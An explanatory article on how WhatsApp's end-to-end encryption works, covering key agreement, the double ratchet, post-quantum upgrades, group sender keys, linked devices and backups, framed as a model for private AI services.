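# End-to-end encryption in WhatsApp as a model for private AI services

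## Who can read a message, and what end-to-end encryption changes

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys that make the messages readable. The company that carries the messages cannot read them. WhatsApp, the messaging app that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014, has encrypted personal messages and calls this way by default since April 2016. More than 3 billion people use the app, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026).

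An AI model has to read a question before it can answer. Some models are small enough to run on the phone, but others run on a company's server, which then needs the text. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that AI features are blurring the once-clear line between the people in a conversation and everybody else. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are parts of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator.) Following a single message shows where that line was before AI.

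### One message, three arrangements

Suppose Amina sends Ben the message "The test came back positive." It travels from her phone through a café's Wi-Fi router and an internet company's network to the servers of the provider, the company that runs the service and usually also writes the app. Those servers send it through another network to Ben's phone.

Without encryption, every machine on that route handles the message as plaintext, or readable text. The café owner, the internet company and the provider could all read about Amina's test. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares such a message to a postcard. Ordinary SMS texts still travel this way, according to EFF's *Communicating With Others*. When Canadian and Dutch privacy regulators began investigating WhatsApp, they found that its messages were also unencrypted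 at the time and easy to intercept, especially on unprotected Wi-Fi, according to the Government of Canada's *WhatsApp's violation of privacy law partly resolved after investigation* (2013).

Encryption scrambles text using a key, a piece of data that controls the scrambling and unscrambling. In the second arrangement, Amina's phone shares a key with the provider's server, and the server shares a different key with Ben's phone. The café router and the internet company now handle only scrambled text. The server unscrambles the message, holds it as plaintext, scrambles it again and sends it to Ben. Engineers call this transport-layer encryption, and websites whose addresses begin with "https" use it.

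WhatsApp adopted encryption in transit in 2012. The release note, preserved in iClarified's *WhatsApp Messenger Gets Updated With Encrypted Messages* (2012), told users their messages were "fully encrypted when traveling over Wi-Fi or mobile network". The claim was carefully limited to messages in transit, and the provider could still read everything on the server. According to EFF's *What Should I Know About Encryption?*, law enforcement can request plaintext stored on a company's servers, and anyone who breaks in can leak it.

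With end-to-end encryption, the server no longer has a key that opens messages. Ben's phone generates two matched keys. Anyone can have the public key, which locks messages meant for Ben. Only the private key, which stays on his phone, can open them. Amina's app fetches Ben's public key from the provider, locks the message on her phone and sends it. The router, internet company and server all pass along data that none of them can open. In practice, the two phones use their key pairs to agree on a secret that changes with every message, but the server still cannot read the messages.

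Amina's and Ben's phones are the endpoints, where a message is readable before encryption or after decryption. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel et al., 2023), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, uses "end" only for a sender or receiver of messages and calls everything else on the path an "other system".

WhatsApp kept its phone-to-server encryption when it added end-to-end encryption, so each message now has two layers of encryption. The outer layer hides metadata (data about a message other than its content, such as who wrote to whom and when) from people watching the network. The server removes this layer to see where to deliver the still-encrypted message. The provider therefore learns that Amina wrote to Ben at 14:10, but not what she wrote.

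Whether a chat counts as end-to-end encrypted depends on who controls the endpoints, not on how strong the encryption is. The August 2024 revision of *Encryption Overview* (WhatsApp, 2016) requires that a message stay encrypted from a device the sender controls to a device the recipient controls, with no access for third parties, including WhatsApp and Meta. All WhatsApp chats use the same protocol, but the company does not count a chat as end-to-end encrypted if a business lets Meta host its end of the conversation or if the chat is with Meta's own AI assistant, because Meta runs one of the endpoints.

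### Who might want to read it

A network eavesdropper can be anyone with access to a message's route, such as a stranger on the café Wi-Fi, the internet company, or an intelligence agency tapping a cable. End-to-end encryption is meant to keep them from reading any content. Transport-layer encryption already provides most of that protection, and even a weak version helps. In *Keeping Tabs on WhatsApp's Encryption*, a 2015 test for the German publisher heise, Scherschel judged WhatsApp's phone-to-server encryption of the time breakable in principle but still enough to prevent mass collection on internet backbones. Ristić (2026), in *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way, but Falls Short*, likewise writes that encryption first stopped passive surveillance and that end-to-end encryption brought privacy later. An eavesdropper can still tell that someone is using encryption, so a person who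 switches it on only for sensitive matters reveals which matters are sensitive.

The difference is much larger for hackers who break into the provider's servers. They find plaintext under transport-layer encryption, but public keys and encrypted messages in WhatsApp's design. The original edition of the same white paper (WhatsApp, 2016) states that the server never has access to a user's private keys, and that a stolen user database would reveal no private login credentials. Hackers could still take any metadata the company has kept, or attack the phones directly. They can also do more if they take control of the servers than if they only copy the contents. King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* (2025) reports that researchers who reverse-engineered the app found that whoever controls the servers can still infiltrate chats.

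The provider's staff may be curious, bribed or careless. With end-to-end encryption, an employee with access to the message servers cannot read the messages on them, which prevents the most ordinary kind of abuse. Employees whose jobs give them access to metadata can still see it, and the engineers who write the app still have access to its source code.

Governments with legal powers can order a provider to hand over the data it has. End-to-end encryption is meant to keep message content out of that data, but the provider still has metadata, which can be enough to infer what a conversation was about. EFF gives the example of someone who speaks to an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer, all within an hour. A government can also seek message content by seizing a phone or questioning one of the people in the chat.

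The provider is the hardest adversary to rule out. End-to-end encryption is meant to stop the provider from reading messages in transit, but the provider writes the app, which handles every message in plaintext. Its server also distributes the public keys, so it could in principle give Amina a false one. EFF warns that governments, hackers or the messaging service might be able to secretly change the software so that an app advertised as end-to-end encrypted is not. The Texas attorney general sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that WhatsApp does not provide the encryption it advertises. The King's College researchers had examined the app itself in 2025 and confirmed that it encrypted messages end to end.

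End-to-end encryption doesn't protect a message from people who can read it on the sender's or recipient's phone. Ben can take a screenshot. A spouse, parent or employer with access to his phone can scroll through the chat, and for many people that is a more likely danger than a court order. If Ben's phone backs up his chats online without encrypting them, the backup's host can read them too.

### "We promise not to look" and "we are unable to look"

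A provider that uses only transport-layer encryption can still promise privacy. It can write a strict policy, limit which employees have access and dismiss those who snoop. But even if the promise is sincere, the plaintext exists on the company's machines, where a thief can steal it, a court can order the company to hand it over, and future management can rewrite the policy that protects it.

When the provider has no key, the privacy of messages already sent mostly doesn't depend on its good intentions. If a court orders the company to produce Amina's message from last month, the company can produce at most a scrambled copy, and the thief can get no more than that. The Christian Science Monitor's *More secrets?* reported as soon as WhatsApp finished its rollout in April 2016 that the company would be unable to comply with orders to release messages, since only the people in a conversation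 hold the key. WhatsApp's *end-to-end encryption*, the founders' blog post of 5 April 2016 announcing the change, similarly included the company itself ("Not even us") with cybercriminals, hackers and oppressive regimes in its list of those who could not see inside a message.

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a 2026 legal analysis of a later Meta product, describes this kind of protection as "architectural rather than contractual".

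WhatsApp's inability to read messages has two limits. First, it depends on the software now running. A provider that cannot read old messages could still ship a new version of the app that copies future ones, whether by choice or because a government insists, so users need some way of knowing what the software does. Second, it covers only content, not metadata. The company can see who writes to whom, and users depend on its policies and the law to govern how that information is used.

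### How WhatsApp made the switch

WhatsApp got its encryption from Open Whisper Systems, a small developer of open-source privacy software that ran its own encrypted messenger, TextSecure. TextSecure's designer, Moxie Marlinspike, announced the partnership in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014), after the two organizations had worked together for about half a year. The latest Android version of WhatsApp already included the TextSecure protocol, which its makers later renamed the Signal protocol, and users were exchanging billions of encrypted messages a day. The encryption did not yet cover group chats, photos or other kinds of phone. WhatsApp had 600 million users in October 2014, according to Fortune's *Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp gets a security boost* (2014).

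In 2015, when WhatsApp's rollout of end-to-end encryption was half finished, Scherschel and colleagues at heise reported that the official app did not show users whether their messages were protected. They had sent messages from ordinary phones to an open-source program that acted as a second WhatsApp user, and printed what arrived before and after decryption. Messages from Android phones arrived end-to-end encrypted, but messages involving iPhones did not. The testers also could not rule out that WhatsApp switched the protection off in certain countries or at the request of an intelligence service. They called the encryption a token effort, which was harsh on a project still under way, but they had a sound complaint that users can't easily rely on a protection that can disappear without their noticing.

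The finished version dealt with much of this. On 5 April 2016, moxie0 (2016) reported in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* that messages, group chats, attachments, voice notes and calls were end-to-end encrypted between up-to-date apps on every platform, from iPhones to old Nokias. The app notified users when a chat became encrypted. Once it detected that a contact's app supported encryption, it no longer sent that contact plaintext, so neither the server nor a network attacker could make it revert. Users could also compare a 60-digit security code to check that they had each other's real keys.

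By then WhatsApp had more than a billion monthly users. EFF wrote that week that hundreds of millions of them were using end-to-end encryption for the first time, and most had only updated an app. The group gave WhatsApp six stars out of seven on its messaging scorecard, withholding the seventh because the code was closed to independent review. It also noted that warnings about a contact's changed key were off by default, and advised users to turn off unencrypted cloud backups.

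### Four questions for any private service

EFF suggests that people choosing a messenger ask whether they trust the app, its technical infrastructure and its policies on law enforcement requests. Four narrower questions are harder to answer with a slogan, and they apply to AI services as well as messengers.

1. Who holds the keys? In a personal WhatsApp chat, the participants' devices do. In a chat with a business that lets Meta host its endpoint, Meta holds the keys for the business's side. The name of the encryption protocol does not answer this question, since both chats use the same one.

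2. What must be trusted? An honest answer is never "nothing". WhatsApp's users rely on the app to do what the company says, on the server to hand out the right public keys, on the phones to be free of spyware, and on each other.

3. How would cheating be noticed? In 2015 an ordinary user had no way to tell whether a WhatsApp message was end-to-end encrypted. Today users can compare security codes, and WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* describes an automatic check of the codes as well. Outside researchers can take the app apart. These methods catch different kinds of cheating, and some depend on somebody taking the trouble.

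4. What stays visible? For WhatsApp the answer begins with metadata: the provider can still see that Amina wrote to Ben, and when.

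## How two phones agree on a key and change it with every message

Amina's and Ben's phones need the same secret key, but everything they exchange passes through WhatsApp's server. The basic method dates from 1976, when the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

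Small numbers are enough to show how two phones agree on a key. Amina and Ben first choose two numbers that anyone may know, the prime 23 and the base 5. Amina then picks 6 as her secret number, and Ben picks 15 as his. Amina raises 5 to the power of 6 to get 15,625, then divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. Ben does the same with 15 and gets 19. Amina sends Ben the 8, and he sends her the 19.

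Each now raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 23 (written "mod 23"). Amina computes 19⁶ mod 23 and Ben computes 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2. The results must match because both have in effect raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15. They now share the secret 2 without either of them having sent it.

An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying 8 by 19 doesn't help, because that adds the two secret exponents, and the shared key depends on their product. The eavesdropper needs to find which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 23. There are only 22 possibilities to try with a prime this small, but nobody has published a way to finish the search on an ordinary computer when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

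Messaging apps use elliptic curves in place of such primes, mainly to save space. Mathematicians know shortcuts for breaking the prime-number version, so a safe prime needs about 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. The secret is the number of times a phone adds a fixed starting point to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. The shortcuts for primes don't work on a well-chosen curve. On Curve25519, the one WhatsApp uses, the best published attack for ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁶ steps. A public key on this curve fits into 32 bytes, which matters because the phone attaches one to every message.

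### Starting a chat while the other phone is off

In the example, Amina and Ben both had to be present to swap numbers. Ben's phone may be switched off when Amina writes, so WhatsApp has every phone leave public keys on the server in advance. In the August 2024 revision of its white paper, WhatsApp lists three kinds:

- The identity key is a long-term key pair that the phone generates when the user installs the app.
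- The signed prekey is a medium-term pair that the phone replaces from time to time. The phone signs it with the identity key, so the server cannot swap in a different prekey unless it swaps the identity key as well.
- The one-time prekeys are a batch of pairs for a single use each. The phone sends more when they run low.

Only the public halves leave the phone. When Amina first writes to Ben, her app asks the server for his public identity key, his signed prekey and one of his one-time prekeys, which the server then removes from its store. Her phone also generates a temporary, or ephemeral, key pair for this session. It then carries out four elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman calculations (ECDH for short) and joins the results end to end. With I for an identity key, S for the signed prekey, O for the one-time prekey and E for the ephemeral key, the formula is:

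```
master secret = ECDH(I_Amina, S_Ben) || ECDH(E_Amina, I_Ben)
             || ECDH(E_Amina, S_Ben) || ECDH(E_Amina, O_Ben)
```

The first two results tie the secret to Amina and Ben. Computing the first in Amina's name requires her private identity key, and computing the second requires either Ben's private identity key or the new ephemeral private key. The other two results depend on the ephemeral key pair, which Amina's phone made for this session alone, and on prekeys that Ben's phone will eventually erase, so even someone who steals both identity keys next year cannot rebuild the secret from recorded traffic.

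Amina's phone runs the master secret through HKDF, a standard function for turning raw secrets into keys, and can then send messages right away. Until Ben replies, each of her messages carries her public identity key and her public ephemeral key in its header. When Ben turns his phone on the next morning, it combines those public keys with its own private keys, calculates the same master secret and deletes the one-time prekey. The server stored and forwarded the public keys but could not calculate the master secret from them.

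If Ben's phone has been off so long that other people have used up his one-time prekeys, the app sets up the session without the fourth calculation. This makes the session a little weaker at the start. Somebody who recorded Amina's first messages and later stole Ben's private identity key and signed prekey could rebuild the master secret, unless his phone had already replaced that prekey and erased the old one.

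Amina cannot use any of this arithmetic to check whether the identity key she received is Ben's, so WhatsApp needs separate checks against false keys.

### A new key for every message

The Signal protocol keeps replacing the keys during a chat. WhatsApp's phones set up a session once and may keep it until someone reinstalls the app or changes phones, so if they used the master secret as the key for the whole chat, one theft would expose years of messages. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) compares the procedure to a mechanical ratchet, which lets a gear turn forwards but not backwards. WhatsApp's version is called a double ratchet because it replaces keys in two ways.

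The faster one moves with every message. Both phones hold a 32-byte chain key, and HMAC-SHA256, a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, turns it into two new values:

```
message key    = HMAC-SHA256(chain key, 0x01)
next chain key = HMAC-SHA256(chain key, 0x02)
```

The message key encrypts one message. The next chain key replaces the old one, which the phone erases. Ben's phone goes through the same two steps and gets the same keys. If Amina's second message arrives before her first, his phone computes both message keys and keeps the unused one until the first message arrives. Keeping it is fairly safe, because nobody can work back from a message key to the chain key.

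WhatsApp's message key is 80 bytes long. Of these, 32 go to the AES-256 cipher that encrypts the text, 32 to a code that reveals tampering, and 16 to a starting value for the cipher. HMAC-SHA256 returns only 32 bytes, so the app must expand that output to 80 bytes, a step that the white paper's formula leaves out.

This first ratchet protects the past and does nothing for the future. Anyone who copies today's chain key can run the same formulas forward and read everything that comes after it on that chain. The second ratchet brings in new secret material. Every message carries a public ephemeral key from the sender's phone, and when the other person replies, the phones do a fresh Diffie–Hellman calculation and mix the result into the root key, a value they have kept since the session began:

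```
ephemeral secret            = ECDH(sender's ephemeral key, recipient's ephemeral key)
new chain key, new root key = HKDF(root key, ephemeral secret)
```

To follow this step, an attacker needs both the old root key and one of the two private ephemeral keys. Each direction of the chat has its own chain, so Amina and Ben never encrypt with the same message key.

### What a thief gets, message by message

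Suppose an attacker has recorded every encrypted message between Amina and Ben from the start. Right after Amina sends message 5, the attacker briefly gets into her phone and copies the current session keys. Ben's phone is unaffected, and all the messages arrive in order.

| Message | Sender | Can the thief read the recorded copy? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Amina | No | Her phone has erased the keys |
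| 3 | Ben | No | Her phone erased this key after reading the message |
| 4, 5 | Amina | No | The stolen chain key has already moved past them |
| *Theft* | | | |
| 6 | Amina | Yes | Its key follows from the stolen chain key |
| 7, 8 | Ben | Yes | The thief has the private ephemeral key that Amina's phone uses to read his reply |
| 9 | Amina | No | Her phone made a new ephemeral key pair after the theft |
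| 10 | Ben | No | It builds on the secret from message 9 and a new key of his own |

Forward secrecy means that stealing today's keys does not unlock recorded messages from earlier, so messages 1 to 5 stay secret. The thief reads messages 6, 7 and 8. Secrecy returns at message 9, and this recovery is called post-compromise security.

Secrecy returns only with a reply, however long that takes to arrive. If Ben goes silent after the theft and Amina writes him forty messages, the thief can read all forty. When secrecy returns also depends on whose phone the thief copied. A phone makes the ephemeral key for its next reply as soon as the other side's new key arrives, so Ben's phone had the private key for his next turn as soon as message 5 came in. If the thief had copied Ben's keys at that moment, message 9 would have been readable too, and secrecy would have returned only with message 10.

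Post-compromise security is best understood as protection against a short break-in by someone who afterwards only listens. Spyware that stays on Amina's phone can copy each new key as the phone makes it, or read the screen. An attacker who also controls the route between the phones could use the stolen keys to answer in Amina's place, with the attacker's own new ephemeral keys, and the chat would not become secure again by itself.

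Forward secrecy also protects less than it may seem to, because people keep their chats. Messages 1 to 5 are still in the history on Amina's phone, where the app shows them to anyone who can open it. Erasing their keys protects only the copies that someone recorded in transit. According to Ristić, when the FBI sought a Washington Post reporter's messages, it reportedly failed to get into the reporter's iPhone, but it forced the reporter to unlock a laptop with a fingerprint, and it read the Signal messages that were still there. The ratchet doesn't limit what such a search can find, though disappearing messages, which the reporter had switched on, do.

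### What the proofs cover

Claims like those in the table are mathematical, so cryptographers can try to prove them. In 2017 Katriel Cohn-Gordon and four colleagues published *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, which analyzed the session setup and the double ratchet together. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole network and can steal various keys, and proved that this attacker still cannot tell a message key from random bits, except where it can be computed directly from the stolen keys, as it can for messages 6 to 8. The proof assumes that a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard to solve, that the functions that derive keys behave like ideal random ones, and that each phone starts with the other's true identity key.

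A proof about a design doesn't show that a program follows the design. Meta (2026) writes that most weaknesses in cryptography come from faulty implementations, not from the algorithms. Signal has therefore been extending its proofs from the design to the code. Connell and Schmidt report that when Signal's engineers designed a new ratchet, they modelled about a dozen candidates in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within its model. The engineers also translate the finished code into a language for machine-checked proofs every time a developer changes it, and the new version does not build if a proof fails.

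Google DeepMind went further in November 2026. Its AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and verified Signal's core protections down to the machine instructions that a processor runs, according to Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Checking the compiled code rules out mistakes introduced when software translates a programmer's text into those instructions. The project took four weeks. It found no new flaws but caught known ones in old versions of Signal, according to a WIRED report quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The test on old versions is reassuring because a method unable to detect flaws would also have found no new ones.

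The proof covers the code for one-to-one sessions and messages, including Signal's newest protections. It doesn't cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, or attacks that learn secrets from side effects such as timing, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers checked a small test program built around that code, not all of Signal's library.

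WIRED counted the result as further support for the cryptography in WhatsApp. That is fair for the design the two apps share, but WhatsApp runs its own software, which DeepMind did not examine. The proofs make it very unlikely that anyone will find a logical flaw in the double ratchet, though they cannot show that WhatsApp's programmers built it correctly.

### If elliptic curves fail

Every proof for the original double ratchet depends on elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman being hard to break. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, would break it by working out private keys from public ones. No such machine exists yet, and in April 2026 Meta cited expert estimates that one is 10 to 15 years away. But an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the machine arrives, so anything that must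 stay secret for that long is already at risk.

The hash functions in the ratchet would remain secure, but they would not protect WhatsApp's chats. An attacker who had recorded a whole session, including the public keys, could compute the master secret, then every chain key and the secret from every later key exchange, and read the whole chat. Post-compromise security would also fail. In the table above, the attacker could compute the secret behind message 9 from the public keys sent with messages 8 and 9.

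Signal has replaced the vulnerable part in two steps. In 2023 it introduced PQXDH, which adds a second, quantum-resistant key agreement to the start of a session. In October 2025 Connell and Schmidt announced a quantum-resistant ratchet for the rest of the conversation. The ratchet uses ML-KEM, a US government standard based on different mathematics. One phone sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a new secret and sends the result back.

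The difficulty was that an ML-KEM public key in Signal's version takes 1,184 bytes and the locked secret 1,088, while a Curve25519 key takes 32. Attaching those to every message would be expensive for people who pay for data. Sending them only occasionally would let an attacker on the network spot the big messages and block them. Signal cuts the data into small pieces and adds one to each message, with enough redundancy that the other phone can rebuild the data from any large enough set of pieces. An attacker would have to block nearly every message to stop the exchange, and the users would notice.

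A full exchange therefore takes a few dozen messages in each direction, so a chat recovers from a theft much more slowly against a quantum attacker than against an ordinary one. Signal's engineers tried to speed this up by preparing several exchanges at once. In their simulations, a single theft then usually exposed more messages, because a phone had to store private keys for several future stages.

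The old double ratchet keeps running beside the new one. Signal mixes a key from each to get the key for the message, and calls the combination the Triple Ratchet. An attacker has to break both elliptic curves and ML-KEM to read a message. During the rollout, two phones could fall back to the older protection if one had not been updated, but only in their first exchange of messages. Signal planned to require the new ratchet everywhere once all its apps supported it.

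This caution looked even better after 2 December 2026, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the encryption in use today. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, urged everyone else to do the same.

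The agencies did not say what the discovery was. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers that elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including Curve25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main evidence is that the NSA wants operators to look for curves of that size but accepts larger curves and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. He also suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the disclosure came from AI companies and a new quantum method would not be a great threat without a big advance in quantum computers, which the agencies did not mention. His argument is good, but the evidence is indirect and nobody has published such an attack. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

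ML-KEM still seems secure. Another finding that week concerned the new standards themselves, but Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) explain in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that it matters only at key sizes far too large to use. They advise ordinary users to keep their software up to date so that they get the better algorithms as soon as these are available.

WhatsApp's users do not yet have quantum-resistant protection. All the key agreements in the 2024 white paper use Curve25519 alone. In February 2026 Ristić described the app's quantum-resistant protection as in progress. Two months later Meta reported that it had begun protecting large parts of its internal traffic, but it did not say whether this included WhatsApp messages. Under Meta's ranking, these messages belong in the most urgent class because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them later with a quantum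 computer.

On 9 December 2026, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing post-quantum encryption on Android* (2026) reported signs of the upgrade in a test version of the app, including a small atom icon to mark protected messages. Despite the headline, the feature was still in development and test users could not yet try it. WhatsApp had given no release date. Until the upgrade arrives, an attacker who breaks Curve25519 can read any WhatsApp chat they have recorded, but would also have to break ML-KEM to read a Signal chat. Messages recorded before the upgrade will remain exposed after it.

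## How groups, linked devices and backups keep the server out

The double ratchet runs between two devices, but Amina may also use WhatsApp on a laptop, belong to a patients' group with 99 other people, and back up her chats in case she loses her phone. Each of these puts messages or keys in more places and involves the server, which copies group messages, keeps the lists of members and devices, and helps people recover their backups.

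### One key for a whole group

Suppose everyone in the patients' group uses a phone and a laptop. When Amina posts from her phone, the message has to reach her own laptop and two devices for each of the other 99 members, or 199 devices in total. In a two-person chat, the app encrypts every message separately for each receiving device, which WhatsApp calls client fan-out. If groups worked the same way, Amina's phone would have to encrypt and upload every message 199 times.

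WhatsApp avoids this with sender keys. The first time Amina posts, her phone generates a random 32-byte chain key and a signature key pair. It combines the chain key and the public signature key into a sender key, which it sends to each of the 199 devices over its existing encrypted sessions. After that, it encrypts each message only once, using a message key derived from the chain key. It signs the ciphertext and uploads it, and the server makes the 199 copies. The server can't decrypt the messages because the sender key only passed through it in encrypted form.

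Amina's phone signs her messages because every group member has her chain key and could use it to encrypt a message as if from her. Only her phone has the private key needed to sign for her.

| Encryptions on Amina's phone | Without sender keys | With sender keys |
|---|---|---|
| Her first message | 199 | 200 (199 for the key, 1 for the message) |
| Each later message | 199 | 1 |
| Ten messages in all | 1,990 | 209 |
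| Ten messages, if one member leaves after the fifth | 1,980 | 406 |

Each device that posts needs its own sender key. If all 200 devices post at least once, they send 39,800 encrypted key copies in total, but each device sends only 199.

### When group keys change

The last row of the table is higher because a member who leaves still has copies of the others' sender keys, so all the remaining members must discard those keys and start again. Adding a member takes much less work. Amina's phone sends the newcomer's devices her current chain key, which lets them decrypt her later messages but not her earlier ones.

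When someone leaves a group, WhatsApp records the departure but does not make a new key until the phone's owner next posts, according to *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, which Albrecht, Dowling and Jones presented in 2025. The delay is harmless because the phone sends nothing under the old key in the meantime.

In community announcement groups, only administrators can post, but everyone else can react. When someone leaves, the administrators replace their keys and the other members keep the keys they use for reactions, which takes less work than replacing everyone's keys. WhatsApp also encrypts each reaction with a key derived from a secret in the original post, so a former member can't read reactions to anything posted after they left.

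Groups keep forward secrecy, but they recover from key theft much less well than two-person chats, because replies don't renew a sender key. A thief who copies Amina's chain key can read everything she posts from that phone until the phone makes a new sender key. In a family group whose membership never changes, that could take a very long time.

A single replacement doesn't fully repair the damage either. Each phone keeps the five latest sender keys it has received from every other device, so it can still decrypt messages that arrive late. If a thief has also copied Amina's private signature key, other phones may keep accepting messages forged with an old sender key. Albrecht and colleagues calculate that full security returns only after the group's membership has changed five times and Amina has posted after each change. Even that assumes the thief can't read the two-device sessions that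 carry the new keys.

Those sessions also recover from compromise less reliably than the double ratchet would on its own, because WhatsApp's apps keep several sessions with the same device. A stolen session that nobody uses does not recover, and it may stay available until 40 new ones have replaced it. Someone who has stolen an identity key can start a new session at any time. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that WhatsApp's two-device channels lack meaningful post-compromise security. They add that this is common among messaging systems in use, and that a WhatsApp user who knows about the theft has a more practical remedy, which is to remove the stolen device.

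### A laptop with its own keys

Amina's laptop doesn't borrow her phone's keys. It generates its own identity key and prekeys, and other people's devices set up separate sessions with it. Her phone remains the primary device and has to approve every companion device, such as a laptop. Linking one with a QR code takes four steps:

1. The laptop displays a code containing its public identity key and a random linking secret. The secret passes from the screen to the phone's camera and never goes to the server.
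2. The phone signs the laptop's identity key and a new list of Amina's devices. It sends these through the server, and uses the linking secret to protect the laptop's part from tampering.
3. The laptop checks what it has received, then signs the phone's identity key in return.
4. The server stores the signatures and supplies them to anyone who wants to write to Amina.

Ben's phone sends nothing to the laptop until it has checked that both signatures are valid. This means the server can't secretly add its own device to Amina's account, as long as Ben's phone has her real identity key.

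Amina can also type an eight-character code from the laptop into her phone. The code has 40 bits of randomness, far too few for an encryption key, so the devices use it to protect a Diffie–Hellman exchange that produces a stronger secret. If she gets the code wrong, the phone lets her try twice more.

To remove a stolen laptop, Amina's phone signs a new device list without it. A dishonest server could keep giving her contacts the old list, but only for a limited time. Each list expires after at most 35 days, and other people's apps then communicate only with her phone until they receive a new one. Two-person messages also carry the date of the sender's latest list inside the encryption, where the server can't change it. According to WhatsApp, a contact's app that sees a newer date stops trusting its old copy within about 48 hours once it is online. Albrecht and colleagues found that the web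 version stopped trusting it immediately.

If the thief has the phone's own keys, Amina has to delete and reinstall WhatsApp on the phone, which creates a new identity key and disconnects all linked devices.

Each device gets its own copy of the same messages. As WhatsApp points out, keys stolen from one device can't decrypt the copies sent to another, but this offers limited protection because someone with the laptop's keys can still read everything that arrives on the laptop.

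A new laptop has no keys for messages sent before Amina linked it, so her phone has to supply the history. The phone encrypts a copy of recent chats with a fresh random key and uploads it, much as it would upload a photo. It then sends the laptop an encrypted message containing the key and a fingerprint of the file. The laptop downloads the file, checks it against the fingerprint, decrypts it, and deletes the file and key once it has saved the messages. The server stores only the encrypted file, which it can't decrypt. But if Amina links a device by mistake, that device gets her recent chats as well as her future messages.

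### Who decides who is in the group

A user's phone must sign for a new linked laptop, but WhatsApp requires no such signature to add someone to a group. According to King's College London, a person who wants to add someone sends a request to the server, which puts the newcomer on the member list and notifies the group. The phones have no cryptographic proof that any member made the request, so anyone who controls the server can add anyone they choose. The next time each member posts, their phone will send their sender key to the new person's devices. The intruder can then read new messages, but not earlier ones.

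Researchers have known about this weakness since 2017, when Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk at Ruhr University Bochum examined group chats in several messengers. *Attack of the Week* (2018), a blog post about their paper, described two-person messaging as in good shape but group messaging as "still kind of a hack". In February 2026, Ristić wrote that WhatsApp still had the weakness. In Signal, by contrast, an existing member must endorse each newcomer.

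Someone in control of WhatsApp's server could easily add an intruder to a group, and Ristić writes that this makes targeted surveillance "trivial". A correctly built app would still show the intruder in the member list, and people in a five-person chat would probably soon notice and remove a stranger. But groups can have up to 1,024 members, and Albrecht and colleagues note that an intruder who joins one that large under the name "Alice" is reasonably well hidden.

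The server can also send different member lists to different people, or even to Amina's phone and laptop. Checking the list on her phone doesn't verify the one on her laptop, and Ben can't check either for her. Comparing security codes by hand is impractical in large groups. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs of members (Meta, 2023), and members would have to repeat comparisons whenever someone joined or changed phones.

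In its reply to the researchers, which King's College London published, WhatsApp did not dispute that the server can add people to a group. It said that members of every group get a notification when someone joins, and that they can also turn on alerts for changes to a contact's security code. The notifications make it harder to join unnoticed, but only if members read them and know who belongs. The security code alerts don't help against an intruder who joins openly with a new account, because no existing code changes.

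In the same study, Albrecht and colleagues also produced strong evidence that the encryption itself works. They reconstructed the protocol from the code of WhatsApp's web version as of May 2023, the company's white paper and some checks of the Android app, and WhatsApp's engineers confirmed their description. They then proved that only the sender and the verified devices of the group's listed members can read a message, even as people and devices join and leave. The proof assumes that each phone starts with the right identity keys, and it takes the server's list of members as given. The researchers call the server's control of that list a critical vulnerability that undermines otherwise strong guarantees.

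The researchers found no sign that the remaining members' apps delete the sender key of someone who has been removed from a group. Unless the app blocks removed members in some other way, they could keep sending messages to the group. The researchers had not searched all the code, so they left open whether this was possible.

### Backups that the cloud company can read

Ben's phone may copy his chats to Google Drive or Apple's iCloud every night. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption does not protect an ordinary backup. Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021) explains that WhatsApp has no access to such a backup and that the cloud service is responsible for securing it. XDA Developers' *Facebook explains how WhatsApp’s end-to-end encrypted backups work* points out that the cloud company can decrypt the backup if it needs to. Amina's test result is in Ben's backup, but she has no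 control over whether the cloud company can read it.

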